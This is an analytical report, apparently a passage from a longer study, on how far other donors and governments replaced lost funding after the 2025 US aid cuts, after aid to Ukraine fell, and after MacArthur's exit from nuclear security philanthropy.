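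Better evidence about cuts may come as recipients use up the money. By mid-2024, those that had received gifts in 2020 had typically spent 60% of them, and 28% of all recipients expected some or a lot of difficulty covering the continuing costs of work the gift had paid for. Researchers could track whether other funders take over those costs. But these recipients have had years to prepare, unlike a grantee whose main funder leaves without warning.

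### From households to foundations

A household can pay for an extra $50 gift by eating out less, but a foundation usually has an annual grants budget, divided into programmes, which its staff can't increase just because a good grantee is in trouble. Suppose a foundation gives $20m a year, including $4m to the affected field, and wants to rescue a laboratory with a $1m grant. The effect on other charities depends on where the foundation finds the $1m.

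| Source of the $1m | Foundation's giving to the field this year | Its giving to other causes this year | Its later giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other grantees in the same programme | No change | No change | No change |
| Another programme | +$1m | −$1m | No change |
| Its endowment | +$1m | No change | About $50,000 a year less |

The last row assumes the foundation pays out 5% of its endowment each year. Money from the endowment adds to total giving this year, but the foundation then gives less later, which offsets part of the increase. Some British donors similarly gave early and then cut back.

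One foundation leader told Smith Arrillaga and colleagues that the foundation had to drop some grantees to move towards large, multiyear gifts, which is direct evidence of substitution inside a foundation. But foundations' budgets aren't completely fixed. *Are Funders Doing Enough to Help Beleaguered Nonprofits?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025) describes a 2025 survey in which 30% of foundations had raised their payout in response to greater demand. Wealthy individuals such as Scott can also give more in any year without moving money from another programme.

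Studies of small donors show that a gift to one charity can be new money rather than money diverted from another, but their substitution rates shouldn't be applied to foundations. A foundation's next annual budget is a better guide than its first rescue grant to how much funding the field will recover, because the board will have had time to decide whether to give the field more money and which other programmes should get less.

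## When a government cuts funding, does other money arrive?

When a government loses foreign aid for its health service, it has to decide in its next budget whether to pay for the lost services itself. Dieleman and Hanlon estimate that governments spend $0.62 less of their own money on health for each extra dollar of aid, but they detected no change in that spending when aid fell. These estimates seem to suggest that governments don't replace lost aid, although their responses to gaining and losing aid may not differ.

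Dieleman and Hanlon compared each year's change in aid with the change in the government's own health spending. They used the generalised method of moments, which usually predicts current changes from earlier values of the data. This can help separate the effect of aid on health budgets from the reverse, such as donors sending more aid because a budget is shrinking.

For increases, the estimate is that governments withdrew $0.62 of each added dollar, with a 90% interval from $0.15 to $1.09. The interval for cuts is wider, from −$0.67 to $1.17. If it is also centred on its estimate, governments replaced about $0.25 of each dollar lost. The gap between the two estimates is then $0.37, with a 90% interval from about −$0.66 to $1.40 if their errors are independent. Governments may therefore replace a much smaller share of a cut than they withdraw after an increase, the same share, or a larger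 one.

The data behind such estimates are also disputed. Murray and colleagues list several published objections to their group's earlier estimate for increases, although Batniji and Bendavid retracted theirs. Estimating a government's own health spending by subtracting aid from the total can also make it look as if the government replaced a cut when it did not. If donors cut $10m but the health ministry keeps total spending level for a year by using aid left over from the year before, the government's own spending appears to rise by $10m, a replacement rate of 1, although the government has added nothing.

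It is still plausible that governments move their own money out when aid arrives more readily than they put it back when aid is cut. A government that gains aid can shift its own money to schools or roads with little opposition. To put that money back after a cut, it has to take it from the schools or roads, borrow, or raise taxes.

### The aid cuts of 2025

The United States froze its foreign aid in January 2025 and then closed USAID, its main aid agency. According to the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries that tracks foreign aid, total aid from its donor members and associates fell from $215.1bn in 2024 to $174.3bn in 2025, a drop of 23.1% after inflation and the largest on record. Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 total was $165.5bn (Malay Mail 2026, citing OECD figures), so the loss was about $50bn. The United States accounted for three-quarters of that, or about $37bn.

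Private donors responded quickly but on a far smaller scale. Emergency funds raised more than $125m within eight months, according to Beaty (2025), in *Private donors raise more than $125M to fund aid programs*. As a share of the American cut, that is:

$0.125bn ÷ $37bn ≈ 0.003

So these funds replaced about a third of 1% of the money. The true share replaced by private donors could be higher, because many foundations and individuals won't report their 2025 gifts until later. GiveWell, for example, said it gave $34m in response to the cuts, but only $1.9m of that went to a programme on the main emergency fund's list. Adding the other $32m raises the share to about 0.4%.

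Using a different measure of the cut changes the rate more, but it stays low. The Center for Global Development's *Foundations in a World of Falling Aid Flows* puts the proposed and enacted cuts to the main US foreign assistance accounts at about $8.3bn, and $125m is 1.5% of that.

Private donors could not have replaced most of the money. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, cites an OECD estimate that American foundations gave about $6bn a year for development between 2016 and 2019. Doubling that would have replaced about 16% of the $37bn cut. Their giving has probably grown since, but to replace the whole cut they would have had to give several times as much.

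Other governments had more money, but most of them were cutting aid too. According to OECD figures, 26 of 34 members reduced their aid in 2025. If the United States accounted for three-quarters of a $50bn fall, the others together gave about $12bn less, which looks like a replacement rate of −0.33. But the American cut probably didn't cause most of the other governments' cuts. The Center for Global Development's *Aid Cuts Are Not Leading to Reforms in Sub-Saharan Africa* attributes the wider cuts to pressure on budgets and the need for more defence spending after Russia invaded Ukraine. Other governments might have reduced their aid by just as much without the American cut.

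According to the OECD, core contributions to the United Nations fell by 27%, mainly because the United States cut its own by 87.2%, while core contributions to the World Bank rose by 6.4% and to regional development banks by 11.9%. These increases don't show that donors were replacing American money, because the banks do different work from the UN agencies that lost it. More detailed figures, due in December 2026, may show whether donors protected particular programmes.

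### A list of 80 programmes

Most of the emergency money went through Project Resource Optimization (PRO), which the Center for Global Development hosted. Its founders came from a USAID team that identified cost-effective programmes and from the office of the agency's chief economist. Working in their spare time or after losing their jobs, they drew up a list of programmes for private donors to save. The list eventually reached 80 programmes, and in September 2025 PRO announced that donors had given more than $110m and funded them all.

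That is an average of about $1.4m per programme, much less than many had received from USAID. PRO had asked organisations to cut their budgets to the essentials. Helen Keller Intl, a charity that works on nutrition and tropical diseases, had a $7m annual budget for a programme in Nigeria and asked private donors for $1.5m. If donors gave the full amount, the programme would survive, but the replacement rate would be only 0.21. Counting rescued programmes would therefore make replacement look much higher than counting dollars.

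Some organisations combined several sources of funding. Beaty reports that Village Enterprise, an anti-poverty charity, received $1.3m through PRO for its work in Rwanda and raised another $2m from its own donors in a special appeal. It also drew on a $7m gift from MacKenzie Scott in 2023, which helped keep essential work going through seven months of uncertainty. That gift wasn't a response to the cut, so it doesn't count towards the replacement rate.

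PRO's donors included foundations that gave more than they had planned for the year. Sasha Gallant, who had led the USAID team, said they did so because they trusted PRO's analysis. The extra money was therefore probably a response to the cuts, though the foundations could give less in later years. Other donors were new. One couple in San Francisco, who had vaguely planned to give away large sums during their lives, gave more than $1m straight away and may give less later as a result.

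Other donors held back. Dean Karlan, the economist behind the Gates Foundation letter experiment, was USAID's chief economist when the cuts began. He told Beaty that some donors were reluctant to replace the government's money because of moral hazard. If private donors pay whenever a government withdraws, the government has less reason to keep paying. A foundation could have the same worry if it thinks another funder is leaving because that funder expects to be replaced.

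Karlan said the cuts had no "rhyme or reason", so other donors had little cause to take the loss of a grant as a judgement on the programme. This was one reason to expect them to replace the money.

### How African governments responded

The governments of countries that lost aid could also replace some of it. The Center for Global Development's *How African Governments Responded to the 2025 Aid Shock* recorded 442 actions, plans and statements by governments in 54 African countries during 2024 and 2025. It scored each on the strength of the response and how closely it was linked to the aid cuts, then compared each country's total score for 2025 with its total for 2024.

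South Africa scored highest. Its national and provincial authorities moved quickly from statements to putting money in their budgets, especially for HIV services. The countries most dependent on aid generally responded least, often with diplomacy or statements but no extra money. *How African governments responded to the 2025 Aid shock* (Bedasso, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, attributes this mainly to tight budgets and weaker administration.

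The scores don't measure replacement directly. An explicit call for help with the cuts earns two points and a new financial commitment earns six, so three calls count as much as one commitment of any size. The tracker also relies on news and government websites, so it probably misses more in countries that publish less online. Comparing each country with its own 2024 total reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

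Budget documents are a more direct test of whether governments replace lost aid. The Center for Global Development reviewed 18 sub-Saharan countries that each received American aid worth at least 0.5% of national income in 2023. Many governments in the region present their budgets in June, about three months after the United States cancelled 83% of its aid contracts, so they had some time to react. Twelve of the 18 acknowledged the cuts or a wider fall in donor support, but only two proposed raising revenue to replace the money.

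Tanzania raised taxes on alcohol, imported vehicles, telecommunications, gaming, and rail and air tickets. Sierra Leone said it needed to broaden its tax base but didn't specify how. None of the 18 countries took concrete steps to move money from lower priorities to essential health services.

This fits Dieleman and Hanlon's low estimate for cuts, but the two measure different effects. Dieleman and Hanlon studied aid that passed through governments, whereas many of the programmes that closed in 2025 were never in a national budget. A health ministry can't simply take over a clinic that an American contractor ran if it doesn't employ the staff or buy the drugs. The review also covers only a few months and would miss money that governments moved during the year. German municipalities took up to five years to adjust to changes in their grants, so later African budgets could still show more replacement.

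### Ukraine

Other donors replaced a much larger share of the aid to Ukraine, a large recipient. The Kiel Institute's *Ukraine support after 4 years of war* (2026) reports that European countries and EU institutions gave Ukraine 67% more military aid in 2025 than their average for 2022–24, and 59% more financial and humanitarian aid. Even though American aid had almost stopped, total military aid was 13% below its 2022–24 average, and total financial and humanitarian aid was about 5% below.

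These figures imply a rough replacement rate. The United States had given an average of €17.3bn a year in military aid, which fell to €0.4bn in 2025, according to Zaikova, in *Military aid to Ukraine from the US in 2025 decreased by 99%*. If Europe gave nearly all the rest, its earlier average, E, has to satisfy:

0.4 + 1.67E = 0.87 × (17.3 + E)

This gives E ≈ €18.3bn, so European military aid rose by about €12.3bn while American aid fell by €16.9bn. The same method works for financial and humanitarian aid, which the United States cut from an average of €13.3bn to nothing.

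The last row of the table covers humanitarian programmes and uses figures from *One year on*, a report by ACAPS, an organisation that analyses humanitarian crises.

| Type of aid to Ukraine | Change in American aid | Change in others' aid | Apparent replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | −€16.9bn | about +€12.3bn | 0.7 |
| Financial and humanitarian, from governments | −€13.3bn | about +€11.6bn | 0.9 |
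| Humanitarian programmes | −$0.48bn | about −$0.7bn | −1.5 |

The first two rates are based on the assumption that Europe would otherwise have kept giving its earlier average. But the war was continuing and Ukraine's budget needs were growing, so Europe might have given more anyway. Much of the new financial support also consists of loans, including a €90bn EU loan agreed in late 2025.

Increases by a few donors can give a misleading picture of humanitarian funding as a whole. ACAPS reports that the European Commission, Italy, South Korea and some others raised their contributions by a total of $52m, equal to 11% of the American cut. But total humanitarian funding fell from $2.7bn to $1.5bn, so the other donors together must have cut more than the United States did. They were reducing aid in many countries, which may explain most of this fall, and some 2025 contributions may not have been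 recorded by mid-December.

At least some of the fall was a response to the American cut. ACAPS found that donors who shared a project's costs with the United States sometimes cancelled or changed the project because the remaining money could no longer achieve enough. This is the fixed-cost problem, in which one funder's exit makes the others' contributions less useful.

European donors had a strong interest in the outcome of the war, which probably explains much of the difference between Ukraine and the African countries. They could also share the cost through EU institutions, which provided almost 90% of Europe's financial and humanitarian aid in 2025, up from about half in 2022. The Kiel Institute says this divides the cost among members in line with their GDP.

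Military aid still depends on individual countries, which shared it much less evenly. Northern Europe, with 8% of the donors' combined GDP, gave about a third of Europe's military aid in 2025, while Southern Europe, with 19%, gave 3%. The Kiel Institute's *Europe largely fills the US aid withdrawal* found that Spain allocated only €10m and Italy €20m in the early months of 2025. The higher replacement rate for financial aid fits the theory that funders do better when they don't have to wait for each other, although weapons may simply be harder to replace than money.

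The Kiel Institute saw no increase in new European aid when American aid stopped in early 2024 while Congress delayed a new package. European countries allocated about €6bn in two months. They may have expected the United States to resume its aid, as it did that April, or they may have needed longer to agree on more money. A study of only the first two months would have missed Europe's later response to a lasting withdrawal.

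### What donors say and what they give

Individual donors could also replace a cut by their own government, if they hear about it. *Heterogeneity in Crowding-Out*, by de Wit and two colleagues, matched Dutch households' reported gifts to 19 large charities with those charities' government funding between 2002 and 2014. The period includes the cuts that followed the financial crisis, but the study analyzes cuts and increases together.

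Across all the charities, an extra euro of government support per household was associated with a 9-cent fall in a donor's gift, too small to distinguish from zero. For the same extra euro, donors gave 35 cents less to health and social charities and 99 cents less to nature charities, while gifts to international development charities did not change significantly.

Donors would replace a smaller share of a cut than a response of 99 cents suggests, because the gifts come only from households that gave to the charity, whereas the study divides government support among all Dutch households. If three in ten households give to a nature charity, and each gives 99 cents more for every euro of government support per household that the charity loses, they replace about 30 cents of that euro. De Wit and colleagues conclude that donations don't make up for cuts even in the fields where donors respond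 most.

News coverage may explain some of the differences, because newspapers often don't report changes in funding. The Dutch Red Cross lost government support between 2008 and 2010 and received slightly more in donations, but the seven newspapers in the study didn't mention the cut. Oxfam Novib, the Dutch branch of Oxfam, received far more coverage when the government announced large aid cuts in 2010. It laid off staff and closed its projects in Latin America, and donations fell in the following years. Donors may have followed the government's judgement, but donations had begun to decline after 2009, so the recession or something else may also have been responsible.

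Dutch charities with more government support tended to spend more on fundraising, unlike the North American charities that Andreoni and Payne studied. If that relationship holds after a cut, charities would fundraise less just when they need new donors.

People respond more when someone tells them about a specific loss. In the Dutch survey experiment on real cuts to a large charity, *Can charitable donations compensate for a reduction in government funding?*, this information had the most effect on people with less empathy, who are normally less likely to give. De Wit says in a summary of his doctoral thesis, *Samenvatting proefschrift Philanthropy in the welfare state*, that informing people this way can raise the number of donors by about 20%. Suppose a charity receives €50m in donations and loses a €25m subsidy. If everyone heard about the cut and the new donors gave as much as the old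 ones, donations would rise by €10m, a replacement rate of 0.4. The actual rate would be lower because a charity can't reach everyone.

The thesis found much less replacement when people weren't hearing about a particular charity's loss. On balance, its scenario questions, household survey and comparison of countries showed either no link between government spending and donations or a positive one. The evidence for a positive link was strongest for the environment, education and research, and international aid. Donors to research might therefore give less after a government cut, but the link could also exist because both kinds of funding were high in some countries or periods.

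News of cuts to a whole cause may even reduce public support for it. GlobalGiving UK's *The Psychology Of Giving* (2026) describes an experiment with about 1,000 people in Britain and 1,000 in Germany. In Britain, those who read about their government's aid cuts were less likely to see aid as important than those who didn't, perhaps because they took the cuts as a sign of what their country values. But the messages about cuts could also mention self-interest, so reading about the cuts may not explain the whole difference.

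The same experiment shows that stated willingness is a poor guide to giving. German participants reported less willingness to donate than British participants, but 51% of them pledged some of their participation fee, compared with 35% of the British participants. The pledges weren't real gifts either, because GlobalGiving never deducted the money. The German participants were also younger on average and received a smaller fee, which made a full pledge cheaper.

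Many people want someone to replace the money but don't expect to do it themselves. In Bond's *How government aid cuts influence generosity in the UK and Germany* (2026), about 80% of the British participants and 90% of the German ones said philanthropists should help fill the gap. When GlobalGiving asked who was most responsible for filling it, only 5% in each country chose individual donors.

Replacing government money can also take donations away from other causes. ERNOP (2026), a network of philanthropy researchers, summarised the 19-country comparison of government spending and private giving. In that comparison, more people gave to the environment, international aid and culture where governments spent more on health and social protection. If the higher spending leads more people to give to these causes, cuts to hospitals or benefits could draw donors away from causes that haven't lost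 any government money.

### Which programmes found new money

The size of a cut matters mainly relative to what the remaining funders can afford. PRO's donors could save programmes that needed about $1m each, but not all of USAID's work. European governments replaced tens of billions of euros for Ukraine because they had large budgets and could borrow. A funder that supplied half of a small field's money may be easier to replace than these totals suggest if a few rich donors care enough about the field, but very hard to replace if they don't.

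A sudden cut attracts attention but gives grantees no time to prepare. In the African tracker, most direct responses came in early 2025, just after the United States stopped paying, while governments reacted little to the European cuts announced later. The European donors were reducing their aid gradually, so governments may not have felt the effects yet. This difference therefore doesn't show that more of the money is eventually replaced after a sudden cut.

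The lack of warning caused damage. Donors usually reduce funding at the start of a new project or after giving notice, but organisations in Ukraine lost American money in the middle of projects. ACAPS found that some had to pay unexpected costs for suspending work, bringing staff home and compensating people they had laid off. A grantee in this position needs more than its old grant to continue the same work.

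Programmes with immediate and visible benefits did better in the African responses. Health accounted for well over two-thirds of governments' direct responses, while education hardly appeared. Interrupting HIV treatment can harm people within weeks, but the damage from closing a teacher-training programme takes years to appear. Research is at the same disadvantage when a funder leaves, because the damage is also slow to appear.

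PRO's list helped donors who wanted to give but couldn't assess thousands of programmes themselves. Through it, former USAID staff passed on some of the agency's knowledge to donors who might replace its funding. But PRO chose unusually cost-effective programmes and asked them to shrink their budgets, so they might have attracted money without the list. PRO also extended its work one month at a time because it expected that donations might run out. Donors may therefore have funded every programme on the list partly because PRO listed only as many as it thought it could save.

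Grantees with other donors and reserves were better placed to survive. In a survey of 69 humanitarian organisations in Ukraine, ACAPS found that 30 had lost American funding. Of these, 21 replaced some of the money from other sources, but only one replaced all of it. International organisations were more likely than local ones to get their American funding back, perhaps because they had closer ties with donors and larger reserves. The survey included only organisations that were still operating, and the number working in Ukraine had fallen from 662 to 529 in a year.

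## What happened when a dominant foundation left a small field?

The MacArthur Foundation gave its grantees almost three years' warning before it stopped funding work on nuclear weapons, whereas American aid to Ukraine stopped in the middle of projects. The foundation had supported think tanks, universities and campaign groups in this field, often called nuclear security, for four decades. It made nearly 2,000 grants worth about $550m in total, according to its report *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. The foundation was the field's dominant funder and left completely, so the evidence comes from an actual cut, but it is only one case.

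In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) estimated that private funders gave the field about $47m a year. About $15m of that came from MacArthur, based on its average giving from 2014 to 2020. To replace it, the other funders would have had to increase their combined $32m by almost half. Toma, who led the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations, also found that some of MacArthur's grantees had few other major funders.

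### Why MacArthur left

In 2015 MacArthur made nuclear security one of its "Big Bets", large programmes with ambitious goals and a time limit. This one aimed to end the production of material usable in nuclear weapons and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who worked on the programme, wrote that the foundation no longer saw a "line of sight" to its goals in the time available. MacArthur announced in February 2021 that it would end its nuclear grants in 2023, and set aside about $30m for closing grants, which it called the capstone.

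Grantees objected to MacArthur's reasoning as well as the loss of money. The Arms Control Association asked why the foundation hadn't changed its goal and funded the parts of its nuclear work that were making progress. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, pointed out in Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding* that people had been trying to get rid of weapons material since the 1960s, so it could be unrealistic to expect a breakthrough within five to ten years. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, called the decision "misguided and short-sighted" in a letter to supporters, *‘A big blow’* (Tierney, 2021).

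The MacArthur Foundation explains that the evaluation behind its decision examined only its own strategy and deadlines. Its explanation could still have discouraged other donors, because a funder that sees no path to success may seem to be judging the whole field. Outsiders disagreed about what the exit meant in replies to a post by the writer Benjamin Todd, *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* (2024). One person had consulted several experts, and a minority of them thought MacArthur had good reason to leave because its grants had achieved too little. Another blamed internal politics and changing priorities at the foundation, which would mean other donors had little to learn from its exit.

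The remaining funders showed no clear sign of taking the exit as bad news about the field. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that had funded nuclear work since the 1980s, stayed. The Skoll Foundation told Inside Philanthropy that it had no plans to change its work. Both knew the field well, and the signalling theory predicts that such funders will rely less on others' judgement. A donor considering a first nuclear grant might have reacted differently.

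### A forecast of the gap

When Toma wrote in June 2022, the gap looked manageable. Longview Philanthropy, a regrantor, expected to give about $10m a year to nuclear security, and MacArthur's closing grants would provide roughly another $10m a year until 2023. After that, Longview would replace $10m of the $15m a year that MacArthur had given, and the field's annual funding would fall by $5m to $42m.

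Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* describes a separate calculation that put the gap at more than $7m. The difference may come from the estimate of MacArthur's giving. The foundation gave the field about $100m from 2015 to 2020, or nearly $17m a year, and subtracting Longview's $10m from the annual figure leaves about $7m.

Neither figure shows how much of Longview's money was a response to MacArthur's exit. If the exit caused all of it, the replacement rate would have been 10 ÷ 15, or about 0.67. If Longview would have given the $10m anyway, the rate from its grants would have been zero. In that case, the field would have had $57m a year with MacArthur and $42m without it, a loss of the full $15m.

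The evidence on Longview's motives is mixed. Toma recalls that the other nuclear funders had welcomed Longview "several years ago", which suggests that its interest began before the exit, but Todd describes the $10m as meant to fill MacArthur's gap. Both could be true if Longview already cared about nuclear risk but planned to give more once the field had lost its largest funder. If half of the planned money was a response to the exit, the rate would have been about 0.33.

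### The money that didn't come

According to Todd, the $10m was to come from the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in November 2022, before the programme had properly started. Longview had hired experienced nuclear grantmakers, but they had only about $500,000 to give away in 2023. Even if MacArthur's exit caused all of that giving, the money would have replaced only about 3% of MacArthur's $15m.

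FTX would have collapsed whether or not MacArthur had left, so this failure was unrelated to how donors reacted to MacArthur's exit. But it shows that a planned replacement can be fragile when it depends on one donor. Toma's forecast counted the money under Longview's name, so a reader could easily have missed that the plan relied on FTX.

Other large donors did not take the Future Fund's place. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, raised its standard for new grants and focused on other risks, Todd writes. Its nuclear grants for 2022 totaled about $505,000, according to the forecasting question *What will be the total size of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants* (havlickova.blanka, 2021). Forecasters had given a 41% chance that a donor other than Carnegie or MacArthur would make more than $10m of nuclear grants in 2022, but none did, according to Metaculus' *Will a donor other than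 Carnegie or MacArthur make >$10m* (2021).

The Ploughshares Fund, a grantmaker devoted to nuclear issues, told Inside Philanthropy it wanted to offer flexible grants and support services to fill some of the gap MacArthur left. But Ploughshares had received closing grants from MacArthur, so MacArthur's money may have paid for some of this help.

### Why the totals disagree

The field has a public database, the Peace and Security Funding Map, but its figures vary so much from year to year that they say little about the exit. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists these totals:

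| Year | Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9m |
| 2017 | $72.9m |
| 2018 | $83.7m |
| 2019 | $49.8m |
| 2020 | $33.5m |
| 2021 | $27.2m |

Funding fell by $56.5m between 2018 and 2021, nearly four times the $15m that MacArthur gave in an average year. Most of the fall came before MacArthur announced its exit, and the foundation was still making grants in 2021. Calculating a replacement rate as if its $15m had already gone would therefore give meaningless figures of −2.8 with 2018 as the baseline, or 0.6 with 2020.

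Large multi-year grants probably explain some of the swings, if the database records them in the year of the award. The 2021 total also looks incomplete. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reported in February 2022 that MacArthur had recently awarded $21.3m of its closing grants. If all of that belonged to 2021, all other funders combined would have given only about $6m, compared with the $32m a year implied by Toma's figures. More likely, some grants belonged to other years or weren't yet in the database.

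Toma's $47m figure comes from the same funders' group's data, but the table's average for 2016 to 2020 is $57m. If $47m is an average for 2014 to 2020, the field must have received only about $43m in 2014 and 2015 combined. Otherwise, the two figures may include different kinds of grants.

Todd's estimate is the most recent for the whole field. He wrote in 2024 that MacArthur's exit had reduced annual funding from $50m to $30m, and in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* he put the total at "perhaps only" $30m. The replacement rate this implies depends on how much MacArthur used to give, for which there are at least three figures.

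| MacArthur's yearly giving before the exit | Change in other funders' giving if the total fell by $20m | Implied replacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| $15m (Toma's average for 2014–2020) | −$5m | −0.33 |
| $16.7m (MacArthur's own total for 2015–2020) | −$3.3m | −0.2 |
| $20m (Inside Philanthropy's approximate figure) | none | 0 |

Todd may have reached $30m by subtracting MacArthur's roughly $20m from $50m. If so, he assumed that nobody replaced the money, so his figures can't be used to test whether anyone did.

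Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 also complicates the estimate, because it sharply raised fear of nuclear war, which should have encouraged donors to give more even if MacArthur had stayed. If the war alone would have led the other funders to add $3m a year, but their giving stayed at $32m, the replacement rate would be −0.2 even though their total giving had not fallen.

Forecasters had expected little recovery. In Metaculus' *How much philanthropic funding will go to nuclear issues in 2025?* (2022), the median forecast was $17.6m, with a middle range of $7m to $39m. Only six people took part, so this is weak evidence.

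### The consortium of 2025

New money arrived in April 2025, more than a year after MacArthur's last payments. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* reported that Carnegie, Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens had pledged $10.2m over two years. That is $5.1m a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give. Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's nuclear programme, thought people might look back on the pledge as the moment the field revived.

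The consortium's money replaced at most a third of the lost funding, and probably much less. Its funders gave reasons for acting besides the foundation's exit, including the spread of nuclear weapons and new risks from AI and military activity in space. Some of them already funded the field, so they may have moved money into the consortium that they would otherwise have given to nuclear work separately.

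Carnegie provided about $3m of the $5.44m in the consortium's first awards, in January 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the 12 projects funded. Carnegie's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026), published the same day, lists 20 of its own grants, eight of which were its contributions to consortium projects. Together, the two announcements cover about $10.7m in grants. Adding their totals would give $13.6m because it would count those eight grants twice.

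Carnegie gave $3m to the consortium's first round, and other funders gave about $2.5m. If those other funders gave that much every year, and would have given none of it to the field had MacArthur stayed, the replacement rate would be 0.16. Longview was already making some nuclear grants, so even 0.16 may be too high.

MacArthur had given many organisations flexible support over several years, whereas the consortium funded specific projects, such as modelling how a conflict in orbit could turn nuclear. One of the winners, the Council on Strategic Risks, had also received a closing grant from MacArthur. But neither the Arms Control Association nor Tierney's centre appears on the consortium's list or on Carnegie's.

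The 12 awards drew nearly 500 applications, of which about one in 40 succeeded. Many people therefore wanted money for nuclear work, but they had not necessarily lost funding when MacArthur left, because organisations and researchers anywhere in the world could apply.

### What happened to organisations and staff

Some grantees stood to lose a large share of their income. MacArthur gave the Arms Control Association $400,000 a year, a quarter of the $1.6m budget that paid for the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff. It gave Tierney's centre $335,000 a year, about 28% of a budget of around $1.2m. Both organisations asked individual supporters for help in July 2021, soon after the news site Politico reported MacArthur's exit.

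By early 2024 Tierney had told Inside Philanthropy that his centre was "very stable" and would adjust. It may have found new donors, reduced its spending or done both. His statement is also hard to compare with the fundraising letter, because organisations have reason to make a loss sound urgent when they ask for money and to sound confident when they speak to the press.

The best evidence on replacement comes from an evaluation of the closing grants, the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). The consultancy ORS Impact carried out 62 interviews for it with grantees, funders and experts between December 2022 and July 2024, paying particular attention to ten "anchor" organisations that MacArthur wanted to help survive. All ten had tried to raise money, and nearly half had found some replacement funding.

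That roughly caps the replacement rate for this group. "Nearly half" of ten means at most four organisations. If all ten had equal grants and those four each replaced the full amount, the rate would be 0.4. If they each replaced half, it would be 0.2. MacArthur had chosen these organisations because they mattered to the field, and had given them flexible money during the exit, so its other former grantees may have done worse. But the interviews ended only about seven months after the last payments, so some new support may have come later.

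There is much less evidence about staff. Toma predicted with "very high confidence" that the exit would cause a massive and possibly irreversible loss of expertise. Todd expected people with decades of experience to be unable to get jobs in the field. Neither provided data on people who had left.

The evaluation reports that a few grantees had noticed women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Tham and colleagues also found that funding gaps at American laboratories hurt junior researchers most. But the grantees gave no numbers, and people might have left over working conditions even if MacArthur had stayed. American charities list their number of employees in their tax filings, so researchers could compare staffing at MacArthur's former grantees with staffing at similar organisations it never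 funded.

### Two earlier exits

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation left nuclear security before MacArthur did. It gave the field $24.7m over seven years and made its last grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). Hewlett had always meant the programme to be temporary but hadn't set an end date at the start. Other funders that had worked closely with Hewlett felt "blindsided" when it decided to leave without consulting them.

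Hewlett gave an average of $3.5m a year, less than a quarter of what MacArthur would later withdraw. The evaluation came out only months after Hewlett's last grants and left open who would take over the foundation's work, such as building expertise in Turkey and Brazil. MacArthur then launched its Big Bet in 2015, which greatly increased funding for the field. MacArthur was reorganising all of its programmes at the time, and nothing suggests that it was responding to Hewlett's departure. Comparing totals before and after Hewlett's exit could therefore make it look as if its money had been generously replaced when it had not.

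Hewlett and MacArthur had also been two of the five founders of N Square, a joint effort to bring new ideas into nuclear security. N Square's *A New Kind of Initiative* reports that the funders already considered the field "small, siloed, and shrinking". Working together improved coordination but didn't commit any funder to staying in the field.

A larger exit from a different field turned out better. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation spent nearly $170m on improving care for dying Americans between 1996 and 2005, or about $17m a year. It and the other main funder, the Open Society Foundation, reduced their funding at the same time. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's president later called the timing "a mistake" in the preface to *Improving Care at the End of Life* (Patrizi, Thompson and Spector, 2011), though she thought a final challenge grant had made the transition easier.

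Other foundations seem to have been slow to replace the money. The Archstone Foundation made $10.7m of grants for end-of-life care between 2006 and 2018, less than $1m a year. Funders interested in serious illness only began meeting as a group in 2015, and one of them still called it a "small funder field" in a report by Grantmakers in Aging (2023). There may have been other grants, but there is no evidence in these accounts that foundations quickly replaced the $17m a year.

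The field grew anyway. Palliative medicine became a recognised specialty in 2006, and the number of American hospice programmes rose from 3,300 in 2003 to about 5,000 by 2010. By 2008 almost a third of hospitals reported having a palliative care programme. Hospitals and health insurers could pay for this care as part of their normal work, so it no longer depended on foundations.

Nuclear policy groups have no similar source of income. Governments spend heavily on nuclear weapons, but Toma argues that private donors need to fund independent work because governments' aims can conflict with it. A foundation can therefore leave safely, even if no other foundation replaces it, when customers or governments already pay for its grantees' work. The field Robert Wood Johnson left was close to that point, unlike the nuclear field MacArthur left.

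### Did the preparations help?

MacArthur's closing grants gave organisations time, but only part of the money went to keeping existing ones going. Of the roughly $26m in grants that the evaluation covered, $12.8m went to the ten anchor organisations, an average of about $430,000 a year each over three years. The other half paid for projects to bring in new people, rethink nuclear deterrence, and study the security risks of nuclear power as a response to climate change, and those projects would soon need new funders too.

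MacArthur had funded 87 organisations through the Big Bet since 2014, so most of them were not among the ten. Chang and colleagues say the foundation also provided some transitional funding for work connected to the Big Bet. The capstone itself combined tie-off grants with a last new programme.

The flexible money did help some organisations raise funds. According to Chang and colleagues, one grantee used its award to win matching money from an individual donor, and another proposed putting its final grant into an endowment to fund a policy fellowship permanently. An endowment avoids the need for a replacement funder, but it takes a lot of capital.

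It is harder to tell whether long notice raised the overall replacement rate, because no comparable group of grantees lost MacArthur's money without warning. In ACAPS's Ukraine survey, most of the humanitarian organisations that abruptly lost American funding replaced some of it, while a smaller share of MacArthur's anchor organisations did. But humanitarian groups have many more potential donors, and the survey left out groups that had closed, so the comparison doesn't show that notice is useless. Some nuclear funders may also have waited to help because MacArthur was still paying.

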